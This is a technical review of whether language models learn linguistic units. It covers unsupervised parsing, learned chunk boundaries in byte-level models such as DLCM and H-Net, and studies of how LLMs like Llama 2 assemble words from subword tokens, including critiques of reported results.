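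Language models benefit less reliably from trees they learn themselves than from trees supplied by linguists. An unsupervised recurrent neural network grammar, which learned its own trees, reached a perplexity of 90.6, better than a plain recurrent network's 93.2 (lower is better). The tuned PRPN, which also learned its own trees, did worse than both, at 96.7. The two models' trees matched the linguists' about equally well, with F1 scores of 40.7 for the grammar and 41.2 for the PRPN.

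### Trees that change from run to run

If a model discovers structure in language, training it again from a different random start should give similar parse trees. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman tested this in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (2017), using two models that learned trees while judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The stronger model, ST-Gumbel, repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair of words or phrases with the highest score. Trees from separate runs agreed at an F1 of 49.9, compared with 32.6 for random trees and 71.5 for a model trained on parsed sentences. ST-Gumbel's trees matched those in the Penn Treebank at an F1 of 19.0, below the 21.3 for random trees. It formed groups such as "we briefly" and "discussed the", and joined the first two words in 77% of sentences.

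These trees still worked well for the task, which suggests that a grouping can be useful to a network without being a phrase. ST-Gumbel judged 69.5% of sentence pairs correctly, compared with 68.1% for a model that combined words the same way but had learned to parse from labelled trees.

Agreement between runs isn't enough either. Runs of the other model, RL-SPINN, agreed with each other at 92.7, but only because the model had learned to produce left-branching trees for almost every sentence. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) found that retrained copies of one parser agree with each other more than different kinds of parser do, so some of the agreement comes from the copies' shared bias.

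These failures don't carry over directly to language models, which are trained on a different task. On sentences from ST-Gumbel's training task, Williams and colleagues measured F1 scores of 24 for ST-Gumbel and 27 for random trees, and Htut and colleagues later measured 46 to 49 for PRPN. Predicting words seems to be a better way to learn about phrases than judging whole sentences, although the models also differ in design.

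### Unsupervised parsing and large language models

Later parsers match linguists' analyses more closely. The Compound PCFG, which learns an explicit grammar with a probability for each rule, reached 60.1 in its best run. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020) averaged 62.8 over four runs. Its method checks possible phrases with tests like those linguists use, such as whether a pronoun can replace the words. Those tests contain knowledge of grammar, so the method gets more help than PRPN does.

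Parsers can now also be built on large language models. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) notes that these parsers can produce parse trees using what the models learned in pretraining, but don't necessarily learn a grammar with reusable categories and rules. Such a parser may find that "some trees" is a phrase without storing the fact that "some trees" and "the farmers" are the same kind of phrase. The paper also describes SemInfo, a 2025 method that replaces the usual training objective because predicting text better doesn't reliably improve the parse trees. Kawakami and colleagues saw the same mismatch in word segmentation.

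*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), one of the few recent studies to score multi-word chunks, used Llama 4 Maverick to divide texts into chunks and compared these chunks with 8,017 clauses. The chunks recovered 60.85% of the clauses, while chunks with random boundaries recovered 1.90%.

The gap is too large to be chance, but a random control is easy to beat. Many clauses begin or end at a comma or full stop, so a rule that cuts at punctuation would probably recover many of them too, and the comparison doesn't include one. The chunks also come from a trained language model whose training data included a great deal about grammar. They are evidence of how such a model can divide text when prompted to, but not of where a boundary detector places boundaries.

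### Dynamic Large Concept Models

*Dynamic Large Concept Models* (2026), which researchers at ByteDance and several universities presented at ICLR, describes a detector designed to directly find units larger than words. The model, DLCM, reads ordinary tokens and groups about four of them into each "concept". Its developers define a concept as a stretch of text that the model groups together, not as a unit of grammar or meaning, so the name is not evidence about what a group contains.

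DLCM's detector scores boundaries with nearly the same cosine formula as H-Net's, but between tokens instead of bytes. During training it samples boundaries from a sharpened version of the resulting probability, and after training it applies the same threshold as H-Net. The model averages the token vectors in each chunk, and a backbone with vectors twice as wide processes the averages. DLCM enforces its compression target over a whole batch of texts, so one text can have longer chunks than another.

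The developers describe the boundaries as learned end to end, but say they deliberately kept the yes-or-no decision about placing a boundary separate from the prediction loss. They did this because, in an experiment with sequences of 8,192 tokens, a trained detector drifted from about 2,000 chunks to about 4,300, since more chunks made prediction easier. A fixed rule, which cut wherever neighbouring vectors differed by more than a set amount, stayed near 2,000. The vectors still come from training, but the separate decision makes it harder to argue that the boundaries fall where they do because they help prediction.

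#### The 2.69% gain

The developers report that DLCM beat an ordinary Transformer by an average of 2.69 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, but their own scores give a gain of 1.01 points. The Transformer's 12 scores average 41.23%, as reported, but DLCM's average 42.24%, not the reported 43.92%.

Both models also score close to guessing level on five of the benchmarks. One of these is OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where DLCM made its largest gain, 3.0 points. DLCM scores 26.8% there and the other model 23.8%, while guessing would score 25%. On the other seven benchmarks, the average gain is 0.90 points. DLCM's largest loss was 1.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

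The comparison matches the models on computation but not on size, since DLCM has 2.3 billion parameters and the Transformer has 1.3 billion. The preprint's abstract reports the gain at equal inference computation, but the ICLR abstract reports it with about 34% less.

Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the boundaries are in good places. DLCM was not compared with a version that has a boundary every four tokens, and earlier experiments with byte-level models showed that evenly spaced chunks can provide much of the benefit. The larger backbone could account for the rest.

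#### Do the chunks match phrases?

The developers never measured how well the chunks matched phrases or clauses. They chose four tokens per chunk partly because it fits an "intuitive semantic segmentation", and they support this with examples from three texts.

One of these texts is a casual English passage about making coffee. The version with a target of eight tokens divides the passage's first three sentences into eight chunks, including fragments such as "a basic drip machine, which" and "was fine, but a".

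Only the second chunk, from "'ve been trying" to the end of the first sentence, is a complete phrase. The third boundary splits "something so simple", and the boundary before "bit" splits "a bit boring". Even the developers' diagram of the model divides a sentence into "The cat", "sat on" and "the mat", although "on" belongs with "the mat" in a standard analysis.

The version with a target of four tokens divides the same sentences into shorter chunks. Some are phrases, such as "have so many variables" and "a bit boring", but others are not, such as "so simple can". If the two versions had found different levels of the same tree, every boundary in the coarser division would also appear in the finer one, but the boundaries after "which" and "but a" do not.

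Chunk length also varies with the type of text, which the developers take as a sign that the model adapts to meaning. Technical English has the longest chunks, at 10.6 tokens, when the target is eight, and mathematical and scientific text has the longest when the target is four. But chunk length can vary for many reasons, including how predictable the text is, so the variation doesn't show that the chunks are units of meaning.

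Researchers could easily run a proper test by counting how many of DLCM's chunks are phrases in sentences from the Penn Treebank, then comparing the result with those for four-token blocks and for chunks cut at punctuation.

### Sentences

The sentence is the only unit above the word that written English marks fairly consistently, so it is hard to show that a model has discovered sentences rather than just followed the punctuation. DLCM's coarser division of the coffee passage has a boundary at the end of each of the first three sentences, but each of them also ends with a full stop.

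Meta's Large Concept Model (2024) predicts the next sentence as a single vector, but it doesn't have to find the sentences itself. According to the DLCM paper, the Large Concept Model's input is already divided into sentences, and a separate pretrained encoder turns each one into a vector. *The Future of AI* (2025), an overview of the model, describes the encoder's input as sentences or phrases. The model's results therefore aren't evidence that a model discovers sentences.

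A flat detector with a typical target chunk length places too many boundaries to identify sentences. If a sentence has 24 tokens, a model with four tokens per chunk places six boundaries for each sentence end. Even if it finds every sentence end, its F1 for sentences is 2 × 1 / (6 + 1) = 0.29. For an English sentence of 20 words and a boundary every six bytes, the maximum is about 0.10. Finding sentences requires either a higher level of chunks or boundary strengths that are clearly greater at sentence ends.

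*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) looks for signs of sentence endings in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with no boundary detector. As the model processed English stories, surprisal was highest at the first word of a new sentence, much as it is at the first letter of a word. The model's internal vectors varied in more independent directions at the last word of a sentence than elsewhere, and their largest change from one word to the next came immediately after that word.

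He and colleagues then tested whether knowing that a word ends a sentence helps explain these measurements beyond what grammar and word meanings explain. It helped a lot for several measures of the vectors' geometry but very little for surprisal. The analysis may understate the surprisal result because it marked the last word of each sentence, while surprisal peaks one word later.

Punctuation could explain much of the effect on the vectors. He and colleagues kept punctuation in the stories and averaged the vector for each mark with that of the word it was attached to. The vector for the last word of a sentence therefore nearly always included a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, while most other words' vectors did not. Comparing sentence endings with abbreviations such as "Mr.", or removing the punctuation and running the model again, would separate the effect of the full stop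 from that of the sentence ending.

People can find such boundaries without written marks. He and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people listened to natural speech and marked the boundaries between chunks on transcripts without sentence punctuation. The listeners were more likely to mark a boundary where fewer grammatical links were incomplete, such as the link between a subject and a verb that had not yet been spoken. This held even after He and colleagues accounted for prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. They did not give the language model the same test, so their results don't show whether it can find the ends of sentences from grammar and meaning alone.

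## What boundaries show about a model's internal representations

A boundary at the edge of a word or morpheme shows where a model cut the text, but not what it stored about the unit next to the cut.

### Position, content and use

To show that a model represents a unit, researchers need evidence about content and use as well as position:

| Finding | Question about "reaping" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
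| A boundary coincides with a unit | Does a chunk start between "reap" and "ing"? | A boundary score, compared with guessing and simple rules |
| A vector contains information about the unit | Can a small classifier detect the ending "-ing" from the chunk's vector? | A probe, compared with a control |
| The model uses the information | Does changing the vector change the predictions as expected? | An intervention |

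A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as singular or plural, from a model's vectors. It can succeed by memorising each word's label. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which looks for word identity and inflection in models from BERT to Llama 3.1, therefore reports selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the linguistic labels minus its accuracy on a control task. A typical control task gives each word an arbitrary label, which the probe can only memorise.

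Probing learned chunks requires a further control, because the encoder's vector at any byte can carry information about earlier bytes. A probe that detects "reap" at a boundary might detect it just as well one byte later, where there is no boundary. Only a difference between the two positions would link the information to the boundary.

Researchers need to check how much of a probe's success comes from the input itself. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) looked for nine kinds of linguistic structure in six models trained on 831 hours of spoken Dutch. They compared these models with one trained on 900 hours of other sounds, because some apparent linguistic structure might only reflect acoustics. Different kinds of structure developed in different layers and at different times in training.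 The models produce a vector every 20 milliseconds and have no boundary detector, so a model can organise linguistic information without marking boundaries.

### The path around the backbone

Even accurate predictions reveal little about what a chunk vector contains, because byte-level models let information bypass the backbone. In the models of Zheng and colleagues, the decoder receives this sum at each byte:

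decoder input = backbone output for the last finished chunk + encoder vector for this byte

A chunk is complete only at its last byte, so at every earlier byte the decoder uses the backbone's output for the previous chunk. With 16-byte chunks, this is the case for 15 of every 16 bytes. Suppose a model divides "kept reaping until" into the chunks "kept ", "reaping " and "until". After reading the "r" of "reaping", the decoder predicts the remaining letters from the backbone's output for "kept " and from encoder vectors for the letters read so far. The backbone's output for "reaping " is available only at the space, where it helps predict "until".

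The backbone's vector for "reaping " therefore needn't record the word's letters. It more likely contains whatever helps predict the following text, such as the word's meaning and grammatical form.

H-Net's decoder also receives such a sum, but the encoder vector first passes through a trained matrix. Hwang and colleagues designed this path to carry fine detail around the backbone. They initialized the matrix close to zero, so the model has to learn how much detail to send this way.

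The backbone's attention layers can also copy information from any earlier chunk. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this blurs the boundaries and partly explains why their exact positions matter so little. H-Net's smoothing step then blends each output with the one before it. A probe might therefore detect "farmers" in the vector for "reaping" even if the model doesn't treat the two words as one unit.

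A chunk can also have the wrong content even when its boundary is in the right place. *Bolmo* (2025) describes this problem for detectors that imitate a tokenizer without seeing later bytes. Suppose the tokenizer splits "reaping" into "reap" and "ing". The detector can easily recognise that a new token has started once it has read the "i", but the chunk it closes then is "reapi". To close the chunk at "reap", it would have to predict that the token is over before reading the "i", which is much harder. Bolmo's detector sees one byte ahead, so it can match both the tokenizer's boundaries and the content of its tokens. This substantially improved the model's performance.

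Researchers could test the two paths separately by swapping vectors. They could run a model on "The farmers kept reaping" and replace the backbone's output for the last chunk with its output for "sowing" in the same sentence, leaving the encoder's vectors unchanged. If the model then continued the text as if the farmers had been sowing, that would show that it uses the word's meaning from the backbone's output. Swapping only the encoder's vectors would show how much information passes through the other path.

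### Moving boundaries in a trained model

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, moved boundaries in a trained Byte Latent Transformer with about 1 billion parameters. This model accepts any set of boundaries as input, so Zúñiga could change them without changing the model. The test used 294 school mathematics problems with worked solutions containing 796 calculated numbers, such as the 9 in "16 − 3 − 4 = 9". A number counted as correct if the model's top prediction for each of its bytes was right, given the correct text before that byte.

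The model normally starts a chunk at about a quarter of all bytes. Vera Zúñiga reduced this to about a tenth and chose the positions in different ways:

| Chunk starts | Share of bytes | Calculated numbers with a chunk start | Calculated numbers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal entropy rule | 25.5% | 79% | 76.8% |
| Entropy rule, fewer boundaries | 10.6% | 16% | 19.0% |
| After every equals sign, the rest by entropy | 10.6% | 100% | 51.8% |
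| Entropy combined with boundary dependence | 10.5% | 100% | 67.1% |

Boundary dependence measures how much the model's predictions get worse when it loses boundaries. Vera Zúñiga measured the surprisal of the next four bytes under the normal boundaries and under the reduced set, then averaged the difference for each pair of preceding bytes. Losing boundaries raised surprisal by 0.19 bits per byte on average, but by 1.27 bits after an equals sign. The method needs only unlabeled text in the same format.

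Moving some of the boundaries to the equals signs, without changing the total number, raised accuracy by 33 points. The positions therefore had a causal effect on the predictions, which a boundary score can't show. Every calculated number has a chunk start in both of the last two rows of the table, but their accuracy differs by 15 points. The combined rule also places boundaries at the numbers and symbols used in the calculation, so accuracy depends on more than the boundary at the answer.

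When a chunk starts at the "9", the boundary gives the decoder a new backbone output, based on the calculation so far, just before it predicts the answer. The model has not read the "9" yet, so these gains don't show that it stores each number as a unit. Zheng and colleagues provide related evidence from models that can run the backbone inside a chunk. After training, they changed how often the backbone ran inside chunks without changing the chunk boundaries, and the models' predictions of program code generally got better or worse gradually with the amount of computation.

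The test most similar to one with words used Python names that had already appeared nearby in the code. Starting a chunk at each of these names raised accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.1%. The encoder and decoder can probably copy a nearby name without much help from the backbone, so the model can handle the name correctly whether or not it starts a chunk.

A boundary can be useful even when removing it has little effect. Vera Zúñiga also trained small models with entropy boundaries, which rarely fell at calculated numbers. Removing a boundary there did little harm because the models had never learned to use one. The 1-billion-parameter model adapted better to new boundaries. After further training with the reduced entropy boundaries, it got 32.9% of the numbers right with those boundaries and 66.2% with the combined ones, which it had never trained on.

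Researchers could test for morphemes in the same way. They could move the boundary in reap|ing and measure the damage, then do the same with a boundary where the next byte is equally hard to predict but no morpheme starts. If both moves did the same damage, prediction difficulty would be enough to explain why the boundary in reap|ing helps.

### Words assembled from arbitrary pieces

Models with ordinary tokenizers can represent whole words even when the token boundaries are poorly placed. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into n|ort|he|astern, so neither "north" nor "east" is a separate piece. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether such models combine the pieces into a single representation of the word.

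They first tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 represents words differently from meaningless strings. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens and created nonwords by shuffling the tokens, while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A probe given only the last token's vector from a middle layer distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. At the second-to-last token, accuracy was only 61%.

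Kaplan and colleagues conclude from this drop that the probe detects complete words and not just tokens that often occur together. That control is imperfect, because the last token provides more evidence about whether the sequence is familiar. But they saw a similar pattern with nonwords that had a plausible word structure.

They then took words that are normally a single token and split them at random, for example "cats" into ca|ts. For more than 80% of the words, the vector at the last piece in the best layer was closer to the original word's normal vector than to any other vector in the vocabulary. The morpheme boundary in cat|s played no part, since the model received "ca" and "ts". When words contained spelling errors, the model still matched about 40% of them to their correct forms.

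Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for words that never have a single token. They took the vector at the end of each word and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. No layer's vector worked for 23% of the words, so the model doesn't assemble every word this way.

To test whether the model uses the assembled word, they looked at its feedforward layers, which process each position separately. They split the names of countries into two tokens, asked for the capital, and cancelled the feedforward updates that pointed towards the country's name:

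| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Name split into two tokens | 88% |
| Split, random updates cancelled | 74% |
| Split, updates for the name cancelled | 41% |

The random condition is important because cancelling any updates does some damage. Cancelling the same number of updates for the country's name did much more damage, which is good evidence that the model uses the assembled name to find the capital.

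Kaplan and colleagues also used the assembled vectors to build new vocabulary entries for whole words. After they briefly adjusted the new entries, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, Llama 2 predicted 51.9% of tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, compared with 52.2% before. The new entries shortened the input by 10.5 to 14.5% across three datasets. The model could therefore use a single vector in place of several tokens, although it had not learned that vector during its original training.

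### What the last token keeps

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports another sign that models assemble tokens into words. The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to identify nearby tokens from the vector at each position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy in identifying that token and the ones before it fell quickly in the early layers. Most other tokens showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites information about the pieces while it forms a representation of the whole.

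"Erasure" may be too strong a word. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, Llama 2 could write out all the tokens of a word from a vector in layers 5 to 7. That vector must still have contained the information needed to produce them, perhaps as the identity of the word. The linear probes couldn't read it in that form, so a failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing.

### Later tests of word assembly

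In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how a model assembles a word from its pieces by moving parts of the computation from one run of the model to another. They split single-token words in two and measured how closely the second piece's vector matched the unsplit word's vector near the end of the network. By this measure, Llama 2 assembled "poor" well from po|or but did badly with "error" as err|or.

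The splits err|or and po|or both end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on err|or and replaced the output of one attention layer at "or" with its output from po|or. Across 6,409 such pairs, this change alone, made in the second layer, moved the result an average of 53% of the way towards the other word. When two words shared their first piece instead, replacing the attention output had almost no effect, but replacing the feedforward layer's output moved the result 53% of the way. Attention therefore seems to bring information about the first piece to the last position, and the feedforward layer seems to combine it with information about the last piece.

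The same two steps appeared in 12 models from eight families. The number of layers involved varied with how a model encodes token positions, from one to five in some models and from five to ten in others.

In one of their examples, a linguistically sensible split worked worse than one that broke the stem. Given ad|vanced, Llama 2 assembled "advanced" correctly and predicted continuations such as "technology". When they split it as advance|d, which leaves the stem whole, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

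The two studies disagree about how the model produces the word. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the feedforward layers retrieve it from a stored internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue that the model doesn't look up separate entries, because the match improved steadily as they strengthened the feedforward layer's output. But this is weak evidence against a lookup, since a retrieved entry at half strength would probably have a partial effect too. Gradually changing the layer's input would be a better test. Their method also can't cover rare words and names that have no single token to compare with.

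Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, went further and gave models their input one character at a time. They then checked how many of the original tokens they could identify from the models' vectors. These are the results on an easy science quiz:

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Tokens recovered in the best layer |
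|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

All three models recovered many words, but the model that recovered the fewest lost the least accuracy. The number of words recovered therefore doesn't predict how well different model families handle single characters. Within a family, models that recovered more words in their early layers generally handled single characters better.

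Yang and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that pointed towards the recovered word. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started in later layers. This suggests that the models use the recovered words early and then no longer depend on them in that form. Removing an equally large part in an unrelated direction would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to the words.

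These results come from models trained on ordinary tokens, many of which are whole words. They show that a trained model doesn't need token boundaries to match word boundaries in a particular input, but not that a model could learn words equally well if they never appeared as single tokens in training. Hahn and Baroni's character-level networks are better evidence on that point, because they tracked word ends after training on text without spaces.

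### Segmentation without word representations

A program can also divide text into words without representing any of them, even when the text has no spaces. A table of how often each syllable follows another would be enough to find every word boundary in the artificial speech that Saffran, Aslin and Newport played to infants, although the table has no entry for whole words such as "golatu".

Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tried to separate these kinds of information in HuBERT, a model trained on recorded English speech without transcripts. They estimated each phoneme's average contribution to the model's vectors and subtracted it. In other versions, they did the same for sequences of two or three phonemes. They then used the remaining information to find words, with one program placing boundaries where neighbouring vectors differed most and another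 grouping the resulting segments into 13,967 word types.

These are the results with the settings from an earlier study:

| Information removed | Differences within word groups (lower is better) | Word F1 | R-value for boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.162 | 0.513 |
| Single phonemes | 0.463 | 0.169 | 0.513 |
| Two-phoneme sequences (two versions) | 0.490 and 0.474 | 0.162 and 0.160 | 0.506 and 0.502 |
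| Three-phoneme sequences | 0.556 | 0.136 | 0.474 |

The first score measures how much the phonemes differ between segments in the same group. The R-value is 1 if the program finds every boundary and adds no others. Removing single phonemes mainly improved the grouping, with a small gain in word F1. Removing three-phoneme sequences made every score worse.

Huo and Dunbar's likely explanation is that some phoneme sequences are common within words and others occur mostly across word boundaries, so information about sequences helps to find boundaries even without a representation of whole words. However, removing three-phoneme sequences also made it harder for a probe to identify words of three to six phonemes. Segmentation may therefore have worsened partly because information about words was lost.

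Removing information about two-phoneme sequences is a cleaner test, because the probe could still identify most words in the later layers afterward. The removal lowered the R-value by only about 0.01, which is modest evidence that sequence information contributes to segmentation separately from word identity. The experiment doesn't show that a model can segment well without representing words, because HuBERT's vectors contain both kinds of information. The method also needs phoneme labels, so it isn't fully unsupervised.

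### Concepts that a flat division can't show

A division into chunks assigns each byte to exactly one chunk at each level. The information in a model's vectors doesn't have to be divided this way. After "The farmers kept reaping", a single vector could contain the meaning of "reap", the fact that the action is continuing, and the fact that the subject is plural. No boundary can separate these because they share one position.

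Other concepts involve words that aren't next to each other. In "picked the parcel up", the words "picked" and "up" together mean "lifted", but a chunk that contains both also has to contain "the parcel". Units can also be nested. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to represent a word's prefixes before they represent the full word. It also notes that the same letters can have different vectors in different words, as "the" does in "they" and "either".

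Feucht and colleagues tried to use token erasure to divide text into sequences that don't overlap, and their results show how much such a division can miss. They gave a sequence of tokens a higher score if its tokens became harder to identify between two early layers, and a lower score if this also happened to tokens outside the sequence. Their program accepted sequences in order of score, starting with the highest, and rejected any that overlapped with one it had already accepted. In "low bass notes", for example, it chose "low bass", so it could not also choose "bass notes".

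From 500 Wikipedia articles, this method extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names. Some of the others were longer expressions such as "thank you for your understanding", which may also be units for the model, so the true precision is unclear. But the probes had detected erasure in multi-token words in both models, so the low recall doesn't mean the models fail to assemble words.

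Individual neurons can be just as hard to match with single units. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier research that found neurons responding to several unrelated expressions, such as "apple developer" and "Bloomington". Researchers call the storage of several concepts in shared activity superposition, and they often use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them:

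vector ≈ weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

Most of the weights are zero. For "reaping", the features with the largest weights might represent farm work, continuing action and a verb that follows "keep". The feature for continuing action could also be active at "growing" in another sentence. Because each position has its own set of weights, features can overlap and can recur at positions that are far apart.

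*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu et al., 2025) uses "chunk" to mean a pattern that recurs in a network's hidden states, not a stretch of text between two boundaries. In Llama models, Wu and colleagues found patterns that appeared with particular concepts in the input, and altering these patterns could activate or suppress the concept. This is evidence about both what the hidden states represent and whether the model uses that information, and it doesn't require the model to divide its input.

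### Boundaries as an interpretability tool

The best argument for studying learned boundaries is that they are part of the model's computation. They always determine where the backbone runs, whereas a probe may detect information that the model never uses. Researchers can read the boundaries for any text without training a classifier, and can move them to test their effect. In Vera Zúñiga's experiment, comparing the boundaries with the errors revealed that the entropy rule was skipping calculations, and moving the boundaries corrected many of the errors without retraining. Because the backbone processes only one vector per chunk, researchers also have a small number of vectors to examine or replace.

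The best argument against relying on boundaries is that they carry very little information. If a detector marks one byte in five, its decisions can convey at most 0.72 bits per byte:

−0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.72

In the larger one-level H-Net, by comparison, each vector in the backbone has 2,048 numbers, so many different internal representations must be compatible with the same boundaries. For example, a detector that reacts only to the space byte and one that relies on detailed knowledge of words could mark the same positions in ordinary English. Conversely, Kádár and colleagues found that models with very different boundaries can predict text equally well.

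A missing boundary is just as hard to interpret. If a byte-level model never cuts between "reap" and "ing", its encoder might still represent the ending, or its backbone might recover the ending later, much as Llama 2 recovers "cats" from "ca" and "ts".
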